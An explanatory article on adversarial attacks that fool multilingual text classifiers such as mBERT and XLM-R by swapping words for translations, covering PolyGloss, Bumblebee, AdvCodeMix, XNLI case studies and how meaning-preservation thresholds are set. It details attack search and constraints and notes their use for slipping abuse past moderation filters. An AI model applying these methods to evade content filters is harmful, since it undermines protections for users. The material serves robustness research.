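# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers that replace words with translations

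## What is an attack that replaces words with translations?

A word-translation attack causes a text classifier to mislabel a text by replacing some of its words or short phrases with translations into one or more other languages. Someone who knows those languages can still read the altered text and would give it the same label as the original. The first targets were multilingual models, which ought to handle a French word about as well as an English one. The earliest published attacks of this kind seem to date from 2021 and grew out of work on fooling English classifiers with synonyms.

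### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or toxic or acceptable for comments. It usually computes a probability for every class and predicts the most probable one. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper about software for running attacks, gives an example. A sentiment classifier built on Google's language model BERT rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" made the same classifier rate the sentence negative with 100% probability.

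An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs, although the correct label has not changed. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, whose attack produced the "spotless" sentence, wrote the requirement as a pair of conditions:

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

Here F is the classifier, X the original text and X_adv the altered one. Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the similarity threshold ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Jin and colleagues wanted human readers to give the altered text the same label, find the same meaning in it and think it natural. An automatic score only approximates these judgments and can miss real changes. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports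 that one English attack replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday". That would not change the sentiment of a film review, but it could change the correct answer in a test of whether one statement follows from another.

How much the attacker can observe also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate the changes that raise the error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, assumed an attacker who doesn't know the architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit any text and see the prediction and its confidence scores. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, required only the top label. Tan and Joty (2021), in *Code-Mixing on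 Sesame Street*, the paper that introduced word-translation attacks, used the model's loss, a measure of error that can be computed from the class probabilities and the correct label.

### Mixed languages and multilingual encoders

The attacks imitate code-mixing, in which people use words from two or more languages in one sentence, as in "The man que vino ayer" (the man who came yesterday). Tan and Joty use "code-switching" only for a change of language between sentences, while *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, a survey of 327 studies by Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), uses it for changes within a sentence as well.

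The matrix language is the language of the original sentence and supplies the grammar. An embedded language supplies the replacement words. In the example, English is the matrix language and Spanish is the embedded language. When the two languages have different scripts, people often transliterate words, which means writing them in another script. Tan and Joty quote the Hindi–English sentence "Befitting reply to mere papa ne maaraa" (my father gave a befitting reply), in which the Hindi words are written in Latin letters.

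The attacks target classifiers built on a multilingual encoder, a model pretrained on many languages that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). During pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden parts of sentences. Google pretrained the encoder mBERT on Wikipedia pages in 104 languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that mBERT has no marker for the language of its input and no explicit mechanism for giving translations similar vectors. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) then introduced Facebook's XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They pretrained a base version with 270 million parameters and a large one with 550 million on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. They also left out language markers, and wrote that this lets the model handle code-switching better.

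Such encoders are useful because they allow cross-lingual transfer, in which a developer trains the classifier on labelled examples in one language, usually English, and then applies it to languages that have no labelled examples. This works well even between languages with different scripts. Pires and colleagues trained mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, and it then labelled Hindi words in Devanagari with 91% accuracy.

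After training on separate Hindi and English sentences, mBERT labelled the parts of speech in real mixed Hindi–English text with 86.6% accuracy when the Hindi words were in Devanagari, and 50.4% when they were in Latin letters. Training on mixed sentences raised the Devanagari figure only to 90.6%. These 2019 results suggested that mixing languages was a modest problem for this model and transliteration a serious one. But labelling parts of speech is a word-by-word task, and nobody had chosen the mixtures to make the model fail.

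### A case from XNLI

Most of the evidence on word-translation attacks comes from a test set called XNLI. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) took 250 English sentences from each of ten sources and had crowd workers write three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label. That gave 7,500 pairs, of which 5,010 form the test set. Four other workers also labelled each pair, and for 93% of pairs at least three of the five labels, including the original writer's, agreed. Professional translators then translated the premises and hypotheses into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu, and the researchers gave each translated pair the label of its English original.

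In the usual XNLI set-up, described in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019), the premise and hypothesis are both in English during training and both in the target language during testing. The 2018 XNLI paper noted that the two could be in different languages, such as an Urdu premise with a French hypothesis, but did not pursue this. Standard XNLI therefore contains no items that mix languages, and a high score on it is not evidence that a model can handle mixtures. XNLI is still a common benchmark, and *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) calls it canonical.

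One of the pairs that Tan and Joty attacked has the premise "We didn't know where they were going" and the hypothesis "We didn't know where the people were traveling to". The label is entailment, and XLM-R predicted it correctly. The attack left the premise alone and replaced the end of the hypothesis with French:

| | Hypothesis | XLM-R's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | We didn't know where the people were traveling to | Entailment |
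| Altered | We didn't know where *les gens allaient* | Neutral |

"Les gens allaient" means "the people were going". For a reader who knows a little French, the altered hypothesis is, if anything, closer to the premise than the original was, since both now use the verb "to go". The correct label seems to be the same on any reading.

Other cases are harder to check. In one, the attack put Russian and Swahili words into an English premise about aircraft and Chinese words into the hypothesis, and the prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. Few people could check that pair without help. People also sometimes disagree with the official labels of unaltered pairs. When two bilingual annotators relabeled a sample of XNLI, they recovered the official label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones, so some disagreement is to be expected even before an attack.

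### The attacker's problem

Tan and Joty state the attacker's problem in one line. Given a model M, an original text x with correct label y, and a set X of permitted altered versions of x, the attacker looks for

$$x' = \underset{x_c \in X}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}(y, M(x_c))$$

The attack looks for the candidate x_c in X that gives the model the highest loss on the correct label, y. For a classifier, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. The loss is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and about 3 at 0.05, so raising the loss means lowering the probability of the correct label. In a task with three classes, such as XNLI, the prediction is certain to be wrong once that probability falls below one third, because another class must then have a higher probability.

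This formula has no similarity term, unlike the conditions that Jin and colleagues wrote down, so any guarantee that the meaning survives has to come from the choice of X. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls this set the search space and defines it as all texts that the attack can generate from the original and that satisfy its linguistic constraints. Looser constraints on X make the attack stronger but its results harder to interpret, since some of the "errors" may be correct answers for a sentence whose meaning has changed.

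X is also far too large to check in full. The English hypothesis above has nine words. If each word can either stay as it is or be replaced by a single translation in any of the 14 other XNLI languages, there are 15 options per word and about 38 billion versions of the hypothesis alone. A practical attack checks a tiny part of X and uses the worst candidate it finds.

### The four parts of an attack

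Morris and colleagues divide every attack on a language model into four parts, and their scheme applies to word-translation attacks without change. The goal function defines success, which is usually making the model predict any wrong class. The replacement method (which they call the transformation) generates candidates. Constraints remove candidates that differ too much from the original, and a search method determines which of the remaining ones to try on the model, and in what order. The table compares TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' synonym attack, with the attacks of Tan and Joty.

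| Part | TextFooler (synonyms) | Tan and Joty (translations) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong class | The highest loss on the correct label |
| Replacement | An English word with a similar vector | An equivalent word or phrase in another language |
| Constraints | Same part of speech; minimum similarity of word and sentence | Agreement with a translation of the whole sentence; for phrases, a rule on word order |
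| Search | Most important words first | Through the sentence in order, keeping the most damaging version |

A perturbation limit is the largest number or share of words that an attack may change. A word importance score measures how much the classifier's output changes when the attacker masks or removes a word, so that the attacker can start with the words most likely to affect the output. Resampling means drawing a new translation, word position or language after a candidate fails. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes a wrong prediction, though some papers use the same name for the relative fall in accuracy.

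A tutorial for the TextAttack software demonstrates an attack with hardly any constraints. It can replace any word with "banana", except function words such as "the". The attack succeeded on eight of ten news items against a BERT classifier. After one business story was changed to include "Fears for T N banana after banana banana", the classifier labelled it world news with 89% probability. Replacing a single word was enough to change the label of another story, about a card fraud unit. This 80% success rate is very little evidence about whether the classifier understands news, because a human reader could not name the right class for most of these texts either. The success rate of an attack that uses translations is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how the attack preserved the meaning of the text.

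### From synonyms to translations

Alzantot and colleagues built one of the early synonym attacks in 2018. In one film review, they changed "terrible" to "horrific" and replaced a few other words, and the classifier's prediction changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and on 70% of the sentence pairs in an English entailment task. When 20 volunteers labelled altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. In 2019, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. In 2020, Morris and colleagues described sixteen attacks using their four-part scheme, none of which took replacement words from another language.

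Replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning of a text, a problem that a translation in the right sense can avoid, at least in principle. For example, Alzantot and colleagues replaced "runner" with "racer" in an entailment pair, and the model's prediction changed from entailment to contradiction. Contradiction is clearly wrong, but a racer need not be on foot, so a strict reader might also doubt that entailment still holds.

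Tan and Joty, then at Salesforce Research Asia, published two attacks in 2021: PolyGloss, which replaces single words, and Bumblebee, which replaces phrases. To their knowledge, these were the first multilingual adversarial attacks. Others followed within months. *Call Larisa Ivanovna* (2021) simulates code-switching to attack dialogue systems that carry out tasks for a user. *AdvCodeMix* (2021) instead perturbs text that already mixes Bengali or Hindi with English. Work on single-language attacks has also continued, and *destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla classifiers, still lists TextFooler among the standard baselines.

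### Two reasons to build one

One reason to build such an attack is to model a hostile user. A person who knows several languages may want to get abuse or misinformation past an automatic filter while keeping it readable to others who know the same languages. Tan and Joty mention this danger, though they tested their attacks on entailment and question answering, not on a filter. Such a user needs only one version that gets through, and has good reason to use only languages that the audience reads. The user may also see only whether the post stays up, which is closer to the setting of Maheshwary and colleagues than to one where the attacker can compute a loss.

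The other reason concerns people who mix languages with no ill intent. Labelled examples of real code-mixing are expensive, and the number of possible language combinations is enormous. Tan and Joty therefore propose using a model's accuracy under attack as a lower bound on its accuracy on real code-mixed text. They hypothesise that a model that copes with the most damaging mixtures of some languages should also cope with the way people really mix them, but concede that their method learns no mixing patterns from real data. *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, a blog post from their employer, Salesforce, makes the stronger claim that the method can "accurately estimate the lower bound".

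That seems too strong, because the search covers only a small part of X and may miss worse sentences. Real speakers also mix grammar and word endings, which these attacks leave alone, so some of what they write lies outside X. There is also an error in the other direction, because the headline experiments let the attack use up to 15 languages, while most people who mix languages use two. For those people, tests with English and one embedded language are more informative.

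## Where do the translations come from, and how is the right meaning chosen?

When a word-translation attack proposes replacements, it must find words in another language and reject those that translate a different sense of the original word. PolyGloss does this with a dictionary, and Bumblebee does it with aligned translations. Both start from sentences in one language, while AdvCodeMix starts from sentences that already mix two.

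### PolyGloss: a dictionary and a filter

Tan and Joty took PolyGloss's translations from MUSE, a collection of bilingual word lists that Facebook researchers released in 2018. Looking words up in a stored list is much faster than calling a translation system for each one. But a word list gives translations for several senses of a word without showing which sense a given sentence uses.

The usual remedy is a sense tagger, a program that learns from text in which people have marked the sense of each word. Every language needs its own tagger and its own inventory of senses, and many languages have neither. Tan and Joty's substitute needs only a translation of the whole sentence. PolyGloss looks up a word and keeps a translation only if it also occurs in the translated sentence. In symbols, the candidates for the i-th word of a text x are

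$$C_i = \bigcup_{l \in L} \left( D_l(w_i) \cap T_l(x) \right)$$

where L is the set of embedded languages, D_l(w_i) is the set of dictionary translations of the word into language l, and T_l(x) is the set of words in the translation of x into that language.

PolyGloss produced the sentence "Rockefeller έδωσε to السرطان forschung". The Greek word means "gave", the Arabic word means "cancer" and the German word means "research".

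The filter leaves roughly one candidate per language, which also makes the attack much weaker. Many words have no candidate because the dictionaries have gaps. Tan and Joty found no suitable dictionaries for Swahili or Urdu, so they tested PolyGloss on the other 13 XNLI languages. They later machine-translated the English test set into 18 more languages to give the attack more candidate words.

### "Bank" in the filter

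For the sentence "The boat drifted towards the bank", with French as the embedded language, the dictionary might offer "banque" (a financial institution), "rive" and "berge" (both the edge of a river). If the French translation is "Le bateau dérivait vers la rive", the filter keeps "rive" and produces "The boat drifted towards the rive". It correctly drops "banque", but it also drops "berge", which would have been fine. If the translation had used "le rivage" (the shore) instead, the filter would have dropped all three candidates. Dropping a valid translation leaves the attacker with fewer candidates but does not harm the meaning.

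Some translation mistakes can make the filter choose the wrong meaning. For example, an XNLI premise might describe a boat trip, with the hypothesis "They reached the bank". A translator who sees only the hypothesis may well write "banque", the word for a financial bank, and the filter then accepts that sense and rejects the riverside one.

The filter also ignores word position. "The bank bought land on the other side of the river" can be translated as "La banque a acheté un terrain sur l'autre rive". Both "banque" and "rive" occur in the translation, so both pass as replacements for "bank". Tan and Joty argue, probably correctly, that two senses of the same word rarely occur in one sentence, but the filter fails here even though the English word occurs only once.

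A correct translation can still be ambiguous. The Spanish "banco" can mean a financial bank or a bench, so "He fell asleep outside the banco" is less clear than the original, even though the dictionary, the translator and the filter all worked correctly.

A similar problem arises with grammar. One PolyGloss output begins "He vardı yedi hermanas", apparently from "He had seven sisters". Turkish expresses possession with "vardı", which literally means "there was" or "there were". The word therefore belongs in a Turkish translation of the sentence, but after an English "he" it no longer means "had". The filter checks only whether a word occurs in the translation, not whether it keeps its meaning in an English sentence.

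### Bumblebee: phrases from an aligned translation

Bumblebee translates the sentence into every embedded language, aligns the words of each translation with those of the original, and extracts matching phrases as candidates, so it needs no dictionary. It also needs no separate filter for senses, because each candidate comes from the place in the translation that corresponds to the original phrase.

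The aligner compares the vectors that XLM-R base gives to the words of the two sentences, and needs no translated sentence pairs for training. Tan and Joty tried two ways of turning these similarities into word pairs, Itermax and Match. Itermax had done best in its developers' tests but produced noisier pairs here, so Tan and Joty recommend Match, which is more conservative. XLM-R base is also one of the models under attack. An aligner built on its vectors will tend to find translations that the model already represents well, which could weaken the attack on it slightly, though nobody seems to have checked this.

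For the extraction step, Bumblebee uses a method from older, phrase-based machine translation systems. The standard rule accepts a pair of phrases only if every alignment link from a word in one phrase leads to a word in the other. A phrase can therefore replace one of a different length, as when the French "les gens allaient" replaced five English words in the XNLI example. In Tan and Joty's illustration of the whole procedure, the result is "我不知道 what aku supposed to use it for", where the Chinese phrase means "I don't know" and "aku" is Indonesian for "I".

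Tan and Joty judged Bumblebee's sentences more natural than PolyGloss's because the words within a phrase tend to come from the same language. Bumblebee also works for any language with a usable translation system, including Swahili and Urdu. However, it is slower than PolyGloss. On eight graphics processors, Bumblebee took 60 to 90 minutes to attack the standard XNLI test set, while PolyGloss took under 30 minutes even with 31 languages.

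Bumblebee's main weakness is misalignment. Tan and Joty found that the aligner often paired "the" with the Chinese 的, which is a possessive marker rather than an article. The aligner did better with English and French than with English and Chinese, whose word orders differ more. Tan and Joty concede that Bumblebee is not guaranteed to preserve meaning, and they recommend PolyGloss where the meaning of individual words matters most.

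Their published samples contain worse errors than 的. Vietnamese puts a space between syllables, and many Vietnamese words have two syllables, so an aligner that treats each syllable as a word can cut a word in half. Bumblebee turned "Everything I say is true" into "Tất I say is true". "Tất cả" means "all", but "tất" alone can mean "sock". In another sample, "sacrifices interest" became "hy suất", which is not a Vietnamese expression. It seems to join the first half of "hy sinh" (to sacrifice) to the second half of "lãi suất" (interest rate). A classifier may err on such a sentence because the translation is wrong, not because it handles mixed languages poorly.

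### The constraint on word order

Translating words one at a time can also leave them in the wrong order. The French for "red car" is "voiture rouge", but an attack that translated each word in place would produce "rouge voiture".

To prevent this, Bumblebee applies a version of the equivalence constraint, which the linguist Shana Poplack proposed around 1980 after studying Spanish–English speakers. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the constraint as saying that speakers switch languages where the surface structures of the two languages are compatible. Bumblebee's narrower rule blocks a replacement if the previous word is already in the same embedded language and the replacement would disrupt the syntax of the current phrase. Once "red" has become "rouge", the attack cannot change "car" to "voiture". It can still leave "rouge car", which Poplack's constraint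 seems to exclude because French colour adjectives follow the noun. It would also allow "rouge coche", with a Spanish noun, because the rule applies only to neighbouring words in the same language.

Some word-order errors still occur in practice. In one sample, "on the amount of the loan" became "on the 金额的 the loan". Chinese puts the owner before 的 and the thing owned after it, so this reads roughly as "the amount's loan", which reverses the relation.

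Even so, the constraint weakens the attack. On the 13-language test set, XLM-R large kept 11.31% accuracy under Bumblebee with the constraint and 5.22% without it, while mBERT kept 6.10% and 1.19%. Removing the constraint gives the attack more candidates and also more scrambled ones, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

### Human, machine and unsupervised translation

Both attacks rely on a translation of the whole sentence. Tan and Joty used XNLI's professional translations where they could. For other languages they used OPUS-MT, a set of free translation models trained on sentences paired with their translations.

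A professional translation doesn't always give a word the right meaning. One sample has a premise about a fund that gives up interest on its investments, and the hypothesis "The lending fund doesn't get all the interest in some cases". Bumblebee used the Vietnamese "lãi", meaning interest on money, in the altered premise, but "sự quan tâm", meaning attention or concern, in the altered hypothesis. An aligner only pairs words that are already in the texts, so the mistake probably came from the translation. The premise gives no reason to think that the fund lacks attention, so "neutral" would be a defensible answer for the altered sample.

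For many languages no professional translations exist, and too few sentence pairs exist to train an ordinary translation system. An unsupervised system learns from separate, unpaired texts in the two languages. Tan and Joty tried one for English and French, as a proof of concept, and attacked XLM-R base:

| Translation used by Bumblebee | Accuracy of XLM-R base |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.32% |
| Supervised | 49.00% |
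| Unsupervised | 46.78% |

The attack was therefore at least as damaging with the unsupervised system, but this doesn't show that its translations were as good. A poorer translation can lower accuracy further by changing the meaning, and the experiment did not measure how well the translations preserved meaning. The supervised figure is also identical to the one that Tan and Joty report for French on standard XNLI, so it may be based on the professional translations rather than machine translations. French is an easy test because so much French text is available, so the experiment gives little idea of how well unsupervised translation would work for the languages that need it.

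### Translating words without their context

In *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, Birshert and Artemova compared an attack that has no safeguard for word senses with one that uses alignment. They attacked systems that interpret requests about air travel, embedding one language at a time. Their word-level attack translates each word separately with M2M-100, Facebook's translation model for 100 languages. In one case, "what are the flights from las vegas to ontario" became "what sind die flights from las vegas to ontario", where the German words are correct. But translating a word like "bank" separately gives the model no context for choosing the right sense, and no filter is applied afterwards. They acknowledge that the attack ignores context and ambiguity, and call the result a rough lower bound.

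Their phrase-level attack takes its replacements from human translations of the same requests, which a tool based on mBERT aligns with the originals. In their printed example, "please find flights available" became "encontre find flights disponíveis". The aligner wrongly matched "encontre", which is Portuguese for "find", with "please", so the altered request contains "find" in both languages.

The word-level attack did more damage than the phrase-level one. Models trained on all seven languages in the dataset interpreted 83% of requests entirely correctly without an attack, 35% under the phrase-level attack, and 14% under the word-level attack. PolyGloss without its filter also did more damage than Bumblebee. Translations with the wrong sense may explain part of the gap between the two attacks on travel requests, as may words that the aligner left unmatched. Until someone measures these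 effects separately, the larger drop is weak evidence that a model is worse at handling mixed language.

### AdvCodeMix: switching a word in text that is already mixed

The input to *AdvCodeMix* is social media text that mixes English with Hindi or Bengali, with the Hindi and Bengali words written in Latin letters. Because the languages are mixed, the method first identifies the language of each word with a small neural network that uses spelling and sound. It then converts a romanised Hindi or Bengali word back to its own script and translates it into English, so "byaah" becomes "wedding". It translates English words into Hindi or Bengali.

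Identifying a word's language can be hard because some Hindi words look like English ones when written in Latin letters. One of the paper's Hindi–English examples contains "tu use bat kr", in which "use" and "bat" are both Hindi. "Use" means "him" or "her", and "bat" is a short spelling of "baat", or "talk". In one output the method correctly changed "bat" to "talk". If it had treated "bat" as English, it would have looked for the Hindi word for the animal or the cricket bat.

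The translation model uses the surrounding words, but does not always choose the right sense. In the same example, the insult "dumb gal" became "goonga ladki". "Goonga" means unable to speak, not stupid. It is also masculine, while "ladki" (girl) is feminine. In another output, "andar", which means "inside", became "insider" with an extra letter.

*AdvCodeMix* reports that the language switch worked for 87% of the Hindi–English vocabulary and 79.94% of the Bengali–English vocabulary. These percentages measure how many words the method could change, not how many it translated correctly. The switch is the last of three alterations the attack tries on each word, after a phonetic respelling and a repeated letter, so we can learn little about translation alone from the attack's overall results.

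### Original script or Latin letters?

When the embedded language has its own script, the attack must either keep that script or transliterate the word. Tan and Joty generally kept the script because transliterations often have no standard spelling, and they did not want to penalise a model for failing to recognise an arbitrary one. In their samples, for example, Bumblebee's Hindi version of an English sentence has "kese" for "how", while a bilingual person's version has "kaise". For one experiment they converted the Hindi candidates into Latin letters, using published transliteration dictionaries, and accuracy fell further.

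Keeping translations in their original script is fairer to the model but often less like real writing. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, note that people who mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Marathi or Urdu often write everything in Latin letters, largely because it is easier to type. Writers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean usually keep their own script. When native speakers rated machine-written Urdu–English questions for naturalness on a five-point scale, one set scored 2.70 in the original script and 4.12 in Latin letters. The equivalent Hindi–English set scored 4.93 in the original script and 4.54 in Latin letters, although the raters said that Latin letters dominate in informal Hindi–English. The right script for an attack meant to resemble a particular community's writing therefore depends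 on the language.

### Letting a language model write the mixture

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used large language models to write mixed-language text. In principle, a model that reads the whole sentence can jointly choose the word sense, the word form and the place to switch languages. *Linguistics Theory Meets LLM* (Kuwanto, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) builds the equivalence constraint into this kind of generation.

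Mohamed and colleagues compared a language model with an aligner. In the aligner method, software matched the words of an English sentence with those of its Arabic, French, German or Chinese translation, then swapped some of them. In the other method, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the English sentence with gaps at the places to switch, then filled each gap in a separate step with a suitable word from the translation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than a bilingual person, compared unlabelled results from both methods on 300 samples per language and chose the two-step method in every case. The criteria were fluency, depth of mixing, grammar at the switches and coherence. They did not include preservation of the original meaning, which matters most for an attack.

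Winata and colleagues did ask people. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mix English with 12 other languages under four sets of instructions, and native speakers rated a sample of 100 questions per language for naturalness and for preservation of meaning. The average scores out of five were:

| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Naturalness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words or phrases at random | 3.53 | 4.27 |
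| Mix the languages naturally | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Mix naturally and keep English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Mix naturally and keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 |

English grammar, which Tan and Joty used throughout, came last on both scales. The bilinguals who mixed sentences for their comparison often used the other language's grammar instead. Given an English sentence about reorganising the government, one wrote a Chinese sentence that kept only "Americans", "consider" and "government" in English.

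Questions can also keep their meaning but sound unnatural. French–English questions with English grammar scored 4.89 for meaning but only 1.09 for naturalness. An attacker who only needs to be understood might accept that. With Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra, no set of instructions scored above 2.71 for meaning. The naturalness scores for that language are almost identical to the meaning scores, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. If the meaning scores are right, using a language model doesn't solve the problem that Tan and Joty had with missing dictionaries, and the languages with the fewest resources remain the hardest to attack without changing the meaning.

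Other evidence suggests that bilingual readers notice small departures from normal mixing. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (Sterner and Teufel, 2025) collected up to 1,000 real mixed sentences for each of 11 language pairs and paired each sentence with a minimally altered version. Bilinguals consistently preferred the real sentence in every language pair. Larger language models also assigned the real sentence a higher probability more consistently than smaller ones, and the difference in probability was largest when the altered words were closed-class words, such as articles and prepositions. Bumblebee replaces many such words. An attacker could use these probabilities to discard the least natural candidates, but these studies only generated or compared mixed sentences, and none tried to make a classifier fail.

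## How are meaning and the number of changes kept within limits?

PolyGloss and Bumblebee rely on a translation of the whole sentence to keep its meaning. Attacks with English synonyms mostly rely on a similarity threshold and a perturbation limit. An attack that mixes languages can use both, but both were designed for English, and even there they work much less well than researchers assumed in early papers.

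### Cosine similarity and the acceptance rule

To compare two words or two sentences, a program turns each into a vector and measures the angle between the vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96, though vectors used in practice have hundreds of entries.

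TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues use word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms farther apart. Each word has a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about money or a river. A sentence encoder computes one vector for a whole sentence, which can reflect context. Many synonym attacks use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder.

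Under Jin and colleagues' rule, an attack accepts a candidate only if its cosine similarity to the original is at least ε. An attack can apply the rule to each replaced word, to the sentence, or to both with different thresholds. How strict a given ε is depends on the encoder, because encoders spread their scores differently. It also depends on the text's length, because changing one word moves the vector of a long text less than that of a short one.

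If both vectors have length 1, setting a minimum cosine similarity also sets a maximum distance, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). For example, a threshold of 0.98 allows a distance of at most 0.2.

### Limits by count and by share

If an attack may change at most 20% of a sentence's words, rounded down, it can change up to two words in a 12-word sentence, three in a 15-word sentence and none in a four-word sentence. A fixed limit of two words lets it change up to a sixth of the 12-word sentence and half of the four-word one.

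Changes are harder to count when an attack replaces whole phrases or the input is a pair of sentences. In the XNLI example with "les gens allaient", Bumblebee replaced five English words with three French ones, which could count as one change, three or five. If each replaced English word counts as a change, the attack changed 56% of the hypothesis but 31% of the whole pair. It would exceed a 40% limit if the limit applied to the hypothesis alone, but not if it applied to the pair.

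Tan and Joty's published steps for Bumblebee include neither a similarity threshold nor a cap on changes. PolyGloss does keep two successful candidates, those with the highest and lowest loss, and the lowest-loss candidate often has fewer changes.

A low limit mostly helps readability. It does little for meaning, because one wrong word can reverse a sentence.

### Setting thresholds by asking readers

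Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, looked for thresholds that match human judgment. They began with texts altered by TextFooler and by Alzantot and colleagues' attack. Crowd workers saw each original beside its altered version, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers set the minimum at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and the Alzantot attack's averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler had changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

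The 2.70 is a rating of meaning, whereas the volunteers in Alzantot and colleagues' own test judged sentiment, and they usually recognised the original. Both results can be true because a review can stay negative after losing much of what it said. For a sentiment classifier, the label is arguably what matters, while a rating of meaning is more relevant to an entailment task such as XNLI.

The wording of the question also matters. Earlier studies often asked people how similar two texts were, but Morris and colleagues argue that people call texts similar when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

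To set the word threshold, they showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They used the answers to choose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. They then produced altered texts at five sentence thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the altered texts kept their meaning. The sentence vectors came from a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, so the 0.98 threshold doesn't apply to the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses.

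TextFooler with the new thresholds and a grammar checker did far less damage to BERT classifiers:

| Data | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
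| Entailment (MNLI) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop. Without it, success rates rose back to between 53% and 87%. In one review, the original TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". The stricter version changed it to "some clever traits", which also made the classifier err.

Not all of the lost successes were invalid, because a strict threshold also rejects good replacements. Still, the drop is large enough to make attacks with different thresholds hard to compare. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than Alzantot and colleagues' attack, but it required a word similarity of only 0.5, while the older attack required 0.75. Under equal constraints, the older attack's search was slightly more successful. PolyGloss and Bumblebee are also hard to compare because their constraints differ.

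Morris and colleagues also wanted altered texts not to look suspicious. Judges asked to tell real short reviews from altered ones were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with the stricter version; guessing would give 50%. A word-translation attack usually can't meet this requirement, since anyone can see that a sentence contains Greek, Arabic and German. This may not matter for a post meant to evade a filter, because its intended audience is much like the readers in an example from Morris and colleagues, who know that someone has altered a pirated PDF and don't mind.

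### Do 96–99% of synonym attacks change the meaning?

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) extended this criticism to four attacks. Besides TextFooler, they tested PWWS, which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and BERT-Attack and BAE, which use BERT to generate words that fit the context. Crowd workers saw 100 replacements per attack, each in a short fragment of its text, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the meaning was preserved. The table gives the share of replacements rated above 5 ("somewhat agree").

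| Attack | Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Largest share of words changed | Replacements rated above 5 | Success rate on news items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | – | 24% | 85% |
| PWWS | – | – | – | 13% | 65% |
| BERT-Attack | – | 0.2 | 40% | 7% | 79% |
| BAE | – | 0.936 | – | 3% | 14% |

BAE has the strictest sentence threshold of the four but the worst ratings. A word that fits the context can mean something quite different from the original, and the sentence score evidently did not reflect this difference.

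The paper's best-known figure is that 96–99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. This is an estimate, and nobody rated whole altered texts to obtain it. Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and approximated the share of valid attacks as

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of single replacements that readers accept. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack that changes two has about 6%, and an attack that changes three has just over 1%. Averaged over the actual numbers of changes, this gives about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

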